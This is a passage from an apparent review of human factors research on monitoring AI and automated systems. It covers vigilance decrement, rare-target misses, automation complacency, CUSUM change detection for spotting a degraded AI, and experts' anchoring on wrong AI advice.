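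A newer method avoids the problem by varying the strength of the signal. Researchers plot how often people report the signal at each strength, which usually gives an S-shaped curve, and compare the curves from the beginning and end of the watch. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that a stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they respond. A loss of sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses of attention lower the top of the curve, because someone who is daydreaming misses strong signals as easily as weak ones.

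McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, applied this method to 99 young adults and found all three changes. Later studies have mostly found only two, greater caution and more frequent lapses. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* tested 356 people with 40 noisy images a minute, a task meant to encourage a loss of sensitivity. People became more cautious and lapsed more often, but the modelling gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported such a loss, and traced that result to a badly specified model. A preregistered replication by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, likewise attributed most of the decrement to caution and lapses.

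In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) had people answer "short" or "long" for every image, so that they could distinguish a failure to answer from a deliberate "short". Failures to answer became more common over time but did not explain the fall in detection. The criterion rose steadily, while sensitivity (d′) showed no reliable change.

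Most of the decrement in these tasks therefore seems to come from caution and lapses. Klein and Feltmate still think it is unjustified to rule out a loss of sensitivity in all kinds of monitoring, and older results on fast comparisons with a remembered standard give them some support. A nurse on a response team who becomes more cautious about raising an alarm lets borderline patients pass, while a lapse of attention can make the nurse miss even a patient who is plainly in trouble.

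Much of this research used dim flashes and small changes in size, whereas fraud reviewers and security analysts mostly read numbers and text. Gyles and colleagues tested a task closer to their work, in which people saw four three-digit readings for a second and a half and judged whether they came from a normal source or one with a different average. From the first four minutes to the last four, lapses increased and people guessed "yes" less often, but they also estimated the average more precisely. These changes partly cancelled out, so detection changed only modestly. However, one trial in five contained a signal, far more than most response teams see.

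### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like, which is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes its best-known demonstration, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

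The vigilance decrement cannot fully explain this. Mackworth's skips lasted only an instant, but an X-ray or a suitcase image stays on the screen until the searcher moves on (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). According to a leading account, when targets are rare, searchers require more evidence before calling something a target and give up the search sooner. Some laboratory misses happen because people press "no" out of habit after hundreds of "no" answers, and they correct these errors if the experimenter lets them.

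Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a working hospital miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases in the queue had cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers.

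The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so prevalence was not the only difference between the laboratory and the clinic. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is plausible, but a false alarm in the laboratory also did not send a healthy woman for further tests, so the radiologists could report suspected cancers more freely. They wrongly flagged 27% of healthy cases in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, although this difference could be chance. The experiment is good evidence that experts at work miss cancers they are able to see, but somewhat weaker evidence that rarity alone is the reason.

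The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from an airport baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. These results come from a game, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that professional airport screeners are also susceptible to the effect.

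Signal detection theory shows why a sensible person might miss more targets when they are rare. At a d′ of 2, someone who only wants to be right as often as possible should miss 16% of targets when half of all cases contain one. When 1% do, the same person should miss 90%, because almost every doubtful case is harmless. The mistake is to treat misses and false alarms as equally bad. If a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at 1% prevalence is the same as at 50% prevalence when both errors are equally bad, and a reader who requires stronger evidence before reporting a cancer is giving too much weight to false alarms.

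People seem to learn this strictness from feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms a "no". Response teams probably learn something similar. An analyst who investigates an alert usually finds out within minutes that it was false, but may not hear about an intrusion that everybody missed until months later.

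Some researchers dispute that a stricter criterion is the main cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of images and concluded that mind wandering accounts for most of the missed rare targets. An earlier meta-analysis that Caruso and colleagues cite had found a change in criterion but not in sensitivity. The two findings are partly compatible, because a searcher whose mind wanders and who answers "no" by default will make fewer detections and fewer false alarms, as would a searcher with a stricter criterion.

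An AI makes the problem harder for anyone who has to catch its misses. In the earlier hospital example, 20 of 1,000 patients deteriorate, or 2%. Among the 914 patients the software does not flag, only 6 deteriorate, or 0.7%. With the lower threshold, only 2 of the 727 unflagged patients deteriorate, or under 0.3%. As the software gets better at finding events, the remaining ones become rarer, and a person is less likely to notice them.

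### Reliable automation and competing work

When a machine helps with monitoring, people can also become complacent and check it less than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave the first experimental evidence that this complacency makes people worse at detecting failures.

Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those themselves. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

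After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. In a second experiment, participants only monitored the systems, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability was constant.

The misses therefore depended on both trust in the machine and a more pressing task that competed for participants' attention. Neglecting the steering causes trouble within seconds, but an automated gauge can go unwatched for a long time before anything bad happens. The finding about changing reliability is one reason researchers later proposed handing control back to the operator at intervals.

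The automation in this experiment failed repeatedly, which regularly reminded participants of its limits. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave participants a 30-minute session with only one failure, which is closer to what an operator faces when an AI has worked for months.

People doing several tasks at once monitored worse under automation than under manual control. They were also less likely to detect the failure if it came in the last ten minutes of the session than in the first ten. The same decline appeared in a simple watching task. When people had only a complex monitoring task, they detected the failure equally well in both periods.

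People probably monitor poorly when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much. This would explain why participants in the simple task got worse with time even though they had no competing work, which seems to contradict the 1993 result. The complex monitoring task was demanding enough to hold people's attention, and they had no other tasks to distract them. The simple task was closer to Mackworth's clock. A night nurse with twelve patients resembles the participants with several tasks, while a safety driver in a car that steers itself resembles those in the simple task. Reducing the workload would therefore help the nurse but make the driver's monitoring worse.

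Operators are fresh and have seen little of the automation when a failure comes early, but a late failure comes after a long faultless run, when fatigue or boredom adds to any confidence they have built up. Gyles and colleagues cite the 1996 experiment as an example of the vigilance decrement in a realistic task. An organisation that tests staff with a simulated failure in the first ten minutes of a shift will therefore tend to overestimate how well they would do in the last hour.

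In both experiments, a "failure" was a malfunction in the simulated aircraft that the automation did not report. The equivalent in an AI system is an event that the AI misses, not a malfunction of the AI itself. For the participants with changing reliability, each switch from high to low resembled an AI malfunction, but their task was to catch the individual misses, and the experiment did not measure whether they recognised the switch.

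### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people neglect the tasks a machine does for them, they might be less prepared for its failures when it does more. Researchers test this by comparing systems with different degrees of automation. Automation can help a person with four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying out the action. The degree of automation is higher if the system covers later stages or does more within a stage. An alarm that names the fault has a higher degree of automation than one that only sounds, and a lower degree than one that also recommends a repair.

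Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, people did better in routine operation and had less work, but they did worse when the automation failed and were less aware of the situation. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. The losses in performance and awareness were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

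Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Some worked by hand. The others had an aid that diagnosed faults, one that also listed the right actions, or one that carried out the whole repair once the student approved it. All three aids improved performance and reduced effort. Only the students with the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual work when it failed, but complacency appeared with all three aids, including the one that only diagnosed faults.

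Manzey and colleagues also describe two earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft did worse with an inaccurate aid than with none, and the harm was greater when the aid recommended a response than when it only reported where the ice was. In the other, people whose aid would act unless they vetoed it coped better with a breakdown than people whose aid only gave advice. The group with the veto had spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses, perhaps because the aid would act on them. The veto also had a fixed time limit, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

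Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) raised a broader challenge in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They studied licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Most of the experiments behind the meta-analysis had used simpler laboratory tasks, so the effect may weaken when trained crews do familiar work. Wickens and others replied that the study was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Until that dispute is settled, a hospital or bank should test for the trade-off in its own setting and not assume that an AI which only diagnoses will keep its staff alert.

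### When checking rarely is the right thing to do

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that researchers cannot infer complacency from a missed failure alone. Nobody can watch everything, and checking a reliable system takes time from other work. Even a person who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures that happen between checks. To show complacency, a researcher has to establish how often the person should have checked and then show that the person checked less often.

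A simple model gives an idea of what that standard looks like. Suppose that a check always reveals a failure and that harm builds up steadily until somebody notices. Frequent checks cost time, and infrequent ones let harm accumulate for half the interval on average. The total cost is lowest when

*interval between checks = √[2 × cost of a check / (failures per hour × harm per hour of failure)]*

Suppose a check takes one minute of staff time, the system fails once in 1,000 hours, and each hour of undetected failure does as much harm as losing 2,000 minutes of staff time. The best interval between checks is then one hour. If the system becomes ten times as reliable, the best interval rises to about three hours and ten minutes. An operator who follows this longer schedule perfectly has a 16% chance of checking within 30 minutes after a failure. An experimenter who allowed 30 minutes to respond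 would record a miss 84% of the time, and might call the operator complacent.

Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note that defining complacency by the errors it is supposed to cause is circular, and that some researchers now define it by comparing how often a person monitors the system with an optimal rate. They also accept that shifting attention from a reliable machine to manual work may be rational.

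In several eye-tracking studies, people who missed automation failures had looked less at the automated display than people who caught them. Without a benchmark for how often people should check, this difference cannot show that they checked too little. A better test would fix the failure rate and the harm from each error, calculate the best rate of checking, and then change either the failure rate or the harm. People who monitor sensibly should check more when failures become more frequent or more harmful. Complacent people would check less than the benchmark and might not respond to the change at all.

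Some results are difficult to explain as sensible sampling. The constant-reliability group in the 1993 experiment included people whose automation had performed poorly throughout, so they had good reason to keep checking. Two studies that Merritt and colleagues cite moved the automated display to the centre of the screen, where looking at it took almost no effort, but this did not solve the problem. In a later experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that participants opened the readings that contradicted the aid and still did not take them in. These participants had already checked, so trying to save effort by checking less cannot explain why they missed the error.

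Part of what researchers have called complacency is therefore probably a reasonable use of limited time, and part is a failure to attend even when checking takes little effort. Organisations have reason to worry about the reasonable part too. A nurse with too many patients has less time for each check, so it makes sense for her to check the AI less often, but the hospital sets her workload and the patient is harmed if she misses an error. How often she checks also depends on how reliable the AI has been. Once the AI malfunctions, that record is out of date, and an interval between checks that was sensible last week may be far too long.

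### Evidence from modern AI

Most of these findings come from experiments with clocks, flashing lights and simulated cockpits. The recent modelling of the vigilance decrement used abstract displays and no AI. In the hospital experiment on prevalence, radiologists read real mammograms with older computer-aided markings. Both complacency experiments used automation that monitored a few gauges, which participants could check at a glance.

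Checking a modern AI often takes much longer. A radiologist, for example, has to read a scan to verify that it is clear. By the formula above, a check that takes 100 times as long justifies checking a tenth as often, so even sensible operators would catch fewer failures. This is a prediction from the model, not a measured result.

Direct evidence is growing, but it mostly concerns systems that err more often than the automation of 1996. In the fetal ultrasound study, for example, readers usually went along with the AI's misses, but the AI erred too often for its errors to count as rare. Researchers have also tested physicians with a failing AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined readers who worked after an AI. In 1,760 readings, they missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of them, and the readers dismissed the other 13 after the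 AI had correctly flagged them. The 32 shared misses could reflect complacency, but many of the cancers were small or subtle, and the figures do not show how many the readers would have found without the AI.

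## How an operator can notice that an AI has suddenly become unreliable

To notice a malfunction, operators have to detect a rise in the AI's error rate over many cases. They can correct individual mistakes without realising that the AI has begun to make more of them.

Statisticians call this problem change detection. Observations arrive one after another, the process behind them changes at an unknown moment, and the observer wants to find out quickly without raising many false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) plots a series of random readings whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th. The shift is invisible to the eye on the graph, but a simple running score detects it 60 readings after it occurs.

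### The CUSUM test step by step

That running score is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Suppose an AI is normally right in 90% of cases, and a fault lowers this to 60%. The test then works as follows:

1. Record whether the AI's output was right or wrong.
2. Add a number to a score that starts at zero. The number is the natural logarithm of how many times likelier this result is after the fault than before it. A wrong output adds ln(0.40/0.10), or 1.39. A right output adds ln(0.60/0.90), which is −0.41.
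3. If the score is now below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the score has reached the threshold. Otherwise, go on to the next case.

If the first six outputs are right, wrong, right, right, wrong and wrong, the score after each output is 0, 1.39, 0.98, 0.58, 1.96 and 3.35. While the AI is working normally, the score falls by an average of 0.23 per case and keeps returning to zero. Without the reset in step 3, months of good performance would build up a large negative score, which a new fault would have to cancel before anyone was alerted.

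After the fault, the score rises by an average of 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.6 × 0.41, or 0.311 per case. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence each case provides that the change has happened. The expected delay is approximately

*cases until detection = threshold / average rise per case*

A threshold of ln 1000, or 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 cases between false alarms. Dividing 6.9 by 0.311 gives a delay of about 22 cases, during which the AI makes about nine errors instead of the usual two. Xie and colleagues note that when false alarms are rare, no other method can detect the change noticeably sooner at the same false alarm rate.

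### When the operator sees only disagreements

The calculation assumes that somebody learns the truth of each case at once. On a ward, that may take days, and at first a clinician has only her own opinion. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, she and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If she is right 80% of the time, this normally happens in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 26%, of cases. After the fault, the rate rises to 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 44%.

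She can run the same test on disagreements, but each case now adds an average of only 0.075 to the score, so detection takes about 92 cases. Most of her disagreements with a healthy AI come from her own mistakes, and these obscure the AI's. The delay depends heavily on how good she is:

| Who is checking | Apparent errors before the fault | Apparent errors after the fault | Average rise per case | Cases until detection |
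|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows the truth | 10% | 40% | 0.311 | 22 |
| Clinician right 95% of the time | 14% | 41% | 0.218 | 32 |
| Clinician right 80% of the time | 26% | 44% | 0.075 | 92 |
| Clinician right 70% of the time | 34% | 46% | 0.031 | 225 |
| Someone guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 | Never |

These figures ignore overshoot, the amount by which the score jumps past the threshold. They also treat the task as binary, but with several possible diagnoses, the clinician and the AI could both be wrong and still disagree. Finally, they assume the clinician knows how bad the fault will be, since the numbers in step 2 depend on it.

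The most doubtful assumption is that the clinician and the AI err independently, since both probably find the same cases hard. If their errors overlap as much as possible, disagreements rise only from 10% to 20%, and detection takes about 156 cases. The clinician must also form her opinion without the AI's influence. If she defers to the AI in half the cases where she would have disagreed, detection takes about 226 cases, roughly the same as for someone who is right only 70% of the time.

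Sharing records is an effective remedy. A clinician who reads 20 cases a shift needs between four and five shifts to reach 92 cases. Ten clinicians who use the same AI and pool their logs reach 92 in about half a shift, after reading only nine or ten cases each. The pooled log produces a false alarm about every five shifts, the same rate as ten separate logs in total.

The hospital can also make false alarms rarer without delaying detection much. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the interval between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. Raising the threshold to ln 10,000 makes false alarms ten times as rare and lengthens the delay from 92 pooled cases to 122, which is still less than two-thirds of a shift.

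### Physicians with a failing AI

Few clinicians keep such a log, so detection usually depends on someone's impression. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works. All 48 participants were in medicine, but more than a third were final-year students and only 23% were experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help.

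The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could revise their answer. This second procedure is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people commit to a judgement before the AI can influence it.

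Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI because they overrode some of its mistakes, but worse than the judge-first group had done before seeing its advice. The AI's advice thus lowered their accuracy below what they could achieve unaided, which did not decline over the experiment.

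Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, the figure rose to 37.5%. Most participants had therefore rejected some bad advice without concluding that the AI had got worse.

Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help. The two groups performed about equally well overall, and in the last block the judge-first group was right 52% of the time, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and the sound and picture did not match in that block. It is better evidence that judging first does not reliably protect people from a malfunction, although it has reduced overreliance on AI in some other experiments.

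The procedure could still be useful for monitoring. The judge-first group's initial answers stayed about as accurate as before, so a hospital could compare such answers with the AI's to get an uncontaminated record of disagreements. The participants also had this information, but nobody counted the disagreements.

### Why confidence fell before trust

In the judge-first group, participants were significantly less confident in their initial answers in the third block than in the first, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block. Although confidence fell earlier, the total declines were similar. Across both groups, confidence after seeing the AI's advice fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03.

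When a clinician and an AI disagree, either could be wrong, but the AI's advertised accuracy can make the clinician's error seem more likely. If a clinician who is right 80% of the time believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, she should conclude that there is an 86% chance that she is the one who is wrong. If the AI's accuracy has really dropped to 50%, that chance is only 20%. Her self-doubt is reasonable given what she has been told, but it leads her to dismiss evidence that should make her question the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest a similar explanation. Their participants also rated their trust only twice per block but their confidence after every case, so a decline in trust may have been harder to detect.

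The experiment has other limits. The blocks came in a fixed order, so fatigue or practice could have contributed to the results. Participants had no patient to examine and no vital signs to compare with the recording. The collapse was also faster and more complete than many real malfunctions would be, which should have made it easier to notice.

However, some participants who noticed nothing may have been paying attention but had too little evidence, since 40 cases is not many. Someone running the CUSUM test above with the correct diagnoses would have raised an alarm by the end of the third block, whatever the order of the cases within it. But someone who was right 80% of the time and could only count disagreements with the AI would often have reached the fortieth heart sound without an alarm. Too little evidence is a less plausible explanation for missing the mismatched pictures, because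 noticing them required no counting.

### How much feedback matters

If learning the correct answer to each case is four times as informative as a disagreement with the AI, people should notice a bad AI much sooner when they get feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using chatbots that argued for an answer to a reasoning question. Over a series of conversations, some chatbots were always right and others were always wrong.

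When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the helpful chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so they had not learned to tell the two apart. The questions were so hard that people in a preliminary test got only 47% right. As the last row of the table shows, people with that level of accuracy can learn almost nothing about an AI from disagreeing with it. Hospital staff usually know far more about their cases than these participants knew about the questions, so the result probably overstates how hard it would be for staff to judge an AI without feedback.

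Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), a model fitted to participants' choices indicated that their beliefs about an AI's accuracy came to follow its real accuracy closely in three of four conditions. But the participants were learning what the AI's stated confidence meant, which is different from noticing that something they had already learned is no longer true.

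*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed a chess experiment in which the AI's quality dropped abruptly from 80% to 20% after 20 decisions. The share of good final decisions fell from 70% just before the drop to 21% in the next five decisions, then rose to 33% in the five after that. The players' initial choices, made before they saw the AI's advice, did not deteriorate in the same way, so the loss came from following bad advice.

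Of 48 players who had been doing reasonably well, only four got back to 90% of their earlier level within the ten decisions. This is a strict standard because their earlier level included the benefit of a good AI. The partial recovery suggests that people adapt to a collapse this large. Even with the correct answers known, a CUSUM test designed for a collapse of this size would need about eight cases to detect it.

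### Reacting too little and too much

Noticing a change also depends on how strongly people respond to each piece of evidence. In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005), 40 people watched a computer draw coloured balls from an urn with mostly red balls. At any time, the computer could switch permanently to an urn with mostly blue balls. After each draw, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

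Participants knew how different the urns were, called diagnosticity, and the chance of a switch before each draw. The urns ranged from 60% and 40% red in the noisiest version to 90% and 10% red in the most precise, and the chance of a switch ranged from 2% to 20%. Both should strongly affect participants' estimates of whether a switch has happened. After two blue balls in a row, the correct probability of a switch is 17% if the urns are 60% and 40% red and the chance of a switch is 5%, but 92% if the urns are 90% and 10% red and the chance is 20%.

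People adjusted too little for these differences, a tendency that Massey and Wu call system neglect. They react mainly to the signal and not enough to the system that produced it. As a result, they underreact most when signals are precise and changes are common, and underreact less or even overreact when signals are noisy and changes are rare. In this experiment, participants underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions. With the most precise urns and the most frequent switches, a blue ball should have raised their estimates by 23 percentage points but raised them by only 12.

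Practice helps a little. In *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025), 240 students worked with a single pair of urns for 20 rounds, with feedback after each round. The pattern weakened somewhat but persisted to the end, and this time students clearly overreacted in the noisy, stable conditions. Most of the improvement came where signals were precise.

An operator's disagreements with an AI are noisy signals of malfunction, and malfunctions are usually rare. System neglect therefore predicts that operators will sometimes overreact to an ordinary mistake. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw an AI make errors, even though its performance was still within expected bounds. A team that stops using a sound AI after two bad outputs won't have its help during the next event.

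The opposite danger is greatest just after a software update, when the AI is much more likely than usual to have changed. Operators should then treat an odd output as stronger evidence of a change than they normally would, but they may not. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse. A hospital should at least tell staff when an update takes place so that they can allow for the added risk.

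The urn experiments do not explain why the clinicians in Schlicker's study noticed so little, because people watching the urns knew that a switch was possible and how likely it was. The clinicians had no warning that the AI might change, and most seem never to have considered it.

### From surprise to explanation

David Woods and other researchers who study experts at work have examined how people come to consider that possibility, a process they call anomaly response. *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response* defines an anomaly as something both abnormal and unexpected, so what counts as one depends on what the observer thinks the system should be doing. An operator therefore needs specific expectations of the AI to recognize an anomaly in its behavior.

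After the surprise, operators consider competing explanations, test them, and revise them as new findings arrive. In *On Being Prepared to Be Surprised*, an interview with Shorrock, Woods describes surprise as a series of transitions from an initial signal through perception and emotion to reasoning and cooperation with others. The response can break down at any of these transitions.

According to *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004), people who do not react to early discrepancies are usually explaining them away, and may become more committed to their original view with each one. They then abandon that view all at once, if at all. An older theory held that people detect a problem much as the CUSUM test does, by accumulating small discrepancies until they pass a threshold. This did not fit the incidents Klein and colleagues reviewed, which came mainly from a collection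 of more than 1,000 that nurses, firefighters, naval officers and other experts had described in interviews. Because the experts relied on memory, Klein and colleagues treat their account as a hypothesis.

One of their cases shows how people explain away warning signs. A trainee nurse saw a baby's temperature drop over four readings and turned up the incubator's heat each time. Her instructor walked past, noticed the baby's mottled skin and odd colour, looked at the same readings and recognised an infection. Each reading could be explained without an infection, and the trainee had never considered all four together.

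Another case involved an unreliable instrument. A nurse was caring for a large newborn who was pale, sweating and shaking, all signs of low blood sugar. Test strips gave a reading between 45 and 90, above the critical level of 45. She repeated the test several times and still didn't believe the result. The strips may have been faulty, or she may have rinsed them with water at the wrong temperature. Finally she asked a laboratory worker to run a separate test, which gave a reading of 25.

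The nurse succeeded because she had strong evidence that did not come from the strips. Repeating the test could not show whether the strips were wrong, since a faulty batch would give the same wrong answer each time. An operator who asks a malfunctioning AI to analyse the same scan again has the same problem.

### Noticing is not yet diagnosing

The nurse knew that something was wrong before she knew what. Situation awareness helps separate these stages. In the engineer Mica Endsley's widely used definition, it has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what will happen next. Most of Schlicker's participants reached the first level, since they recognised and overrode some wrong recommendations. Few reached the second level and understood that the AI was failing. The rest could not reach the third, where they would have expected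 the next recommendation to be wrong as well.

An operator who notices more disagreements with the AI than usual must choose between at least four explanations. The AI may have malfunctioned, the patients may have changed, the operator may be tired, or the increase may be due to chance. More disagreements during a flu epidemic could mean that the AI is performing worse because the patients are different, even though its software works as designed. Running old cases with known answers through the AI would help distinguish a software fault from a change in the patients.

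Diagnosis often requires knowledge that the person who noticed the problem doesn't have. *Cognitive Work of Hypothesis Exploration During Anomaly Response* describes an incident at an internet company in which one engineer learned from a custom email alert that some requests were failing. The company's normal alerts didn't go off, and its usual logs contained no errors. Colleagues suspected some recently added test servers and removed them, but the failures continued.

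A network engineer with access to the right records eventually found the cause. A new traffic rule had reactivated an old one, which was sending a small share of requests to a server that no longer existed. The engineer removed both rules and the errors stopped, but the team still did not fully understand why the rules had interacted.

The engineers acted before they had an explanation, and when their first attempt failed, they learned where else to look. Hospital staff who suspect their AI has become unreliable can likewise stop relying on it for a few hours while specialists investigate. If operators believe they must prove a malfunction before reporting it, they will report late or not at all.

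### What people see and what automatic monitors see

People are best at noticing outputs that make no sense or that contradict something else they know. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a clinician described an AI note-taker that recorded a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it was not. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, a clinician remembered a heart monitor that reported a STEMI, a serious type of heart attack, when the trace showed no sign of one.

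Operators can notice such contradictions only if they have the other evidence and look at it. Noticing a contradiction is also not enough to detect a change in the AI. Many of the clinicians interviewed about heart monitors had learned from their teachers to ignore the automated readings altogether, so they would not have concluded from one more absurd reading that the software had become worse.

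A drift monitor is a program that tracks an AI's inputs, outputs or errors over many cases and raises an alarm when they change. It can detect slow shifts that nobody would notice case by case. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to find malfunctions at scale. They suggest using tools that track changes in how common a disease is and in the mix of patients, but they did not test such tools.

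| Failure | Operator with one case | Automatic monitor over many cases |
|---|---|---|
| An output is absurd | Often obvious | Easily missed if the output has a normal format and value |
| An output contradicts the patient's condition | Visible to someone who examines the patient | Invisible without data on the patient's condition |
| Accuracy slips slightly everywhere | Invisible | Visible after enough cases |
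| Accuracy collapses in a small group of patients | Looks like a few isolated errors | Visible if the monitor tracks that group separately |
| Alerts stop arriving | Looks like a quiet shift | Visible as a fall in the number of alerts |

What an operator tracks can matter more than which test they use. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% only for patients scanned on one old machine, who make up 5% of the total. Overall accuracy drops 1.5 points, to 88.5%, and a CUSUM test on all patients would need about 5,800 cases to detect it. A separate test on the old machine would need 22 of its patients, or about 440 patients in all. Pooling logs speeds up detection when a fault affects everyone but can delay it when only a few patients are affected. *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* concludes that overall accuracy is not enough,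 and that hospitals should check AI for heart traces across patient groups, recording devices and levels of signal quality.

Some monitors need no human judgement. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the CUSUM test to a language model's text to detect when the model starts to make things up. The paper estimates that each word or word fragment provides about 3.5 units of evidence on the scale used above, more than ten times as much as a fully checked case in the hospital example. At that rate, the minimum delay with a threshold of ln 1000 is about two words or fragments, though this is a theoretical best case from a simplified model and not a measured delay.

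Monitors that track errors can't detect a fault until the correct answers are known. Suppose a clinic handles 50 cases a day and learns the true diagnoses after 30 days. A CUSUM test needs only 22 of those diagnoses, but by the time they arrive, the faulty AI has made about 450 extra errors. The clinicians' own disagreements with the AI are much weaker evidence, but they are available immediately. A pooled log of them would reach 92 cases in two days, after about 28 extra errors.

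## Why experts accept wrong AI advice, and what long use does to their skill

A log of disagreements can reveal a malfunction only if people disagree with the AI when it is wrong. Experts often accept its wrong advice, including in cases they would have judged correctly on their own.

### One tissue sample and four reasons to agree

Pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample because the genetic tests that guide cancer treatment need enough tumour DNA to work. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026, *Stuck on Suggestions*). In a hypothetical case, tumour cells make up 18% of a sample. A pathologist working alone would estimate 20% and choose a more sensitive test, but the AI reports 40%. If she settles on an estimate above 25%, the laboratory may sequence a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation.

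She may anchor on the AI's figure, which means she starts from 40% and adjusts. People usually adjust too little, so she might stop at 30%.

Agreeing with the AI also saves effort. Counting the cells would settle the question but takes too long for routine work, and even a careful estimate by eye takes longer than accepting a number on the screen. *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious disease medicine, calls accepting the AI's answer the mental path of least resistance.

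The software's number also seems authoritative to the pathologist because the hospital bought the software, somebody validated it, and the number looks exact, while her own estimate is a guess. None of this shows that the software works on a slide stained like this one.

Finally, she may doubt her own estimate. Pathologists often disagree widely about such estimates, so she has some reason to suspect that hers is wrong when the AI's is twice as high.

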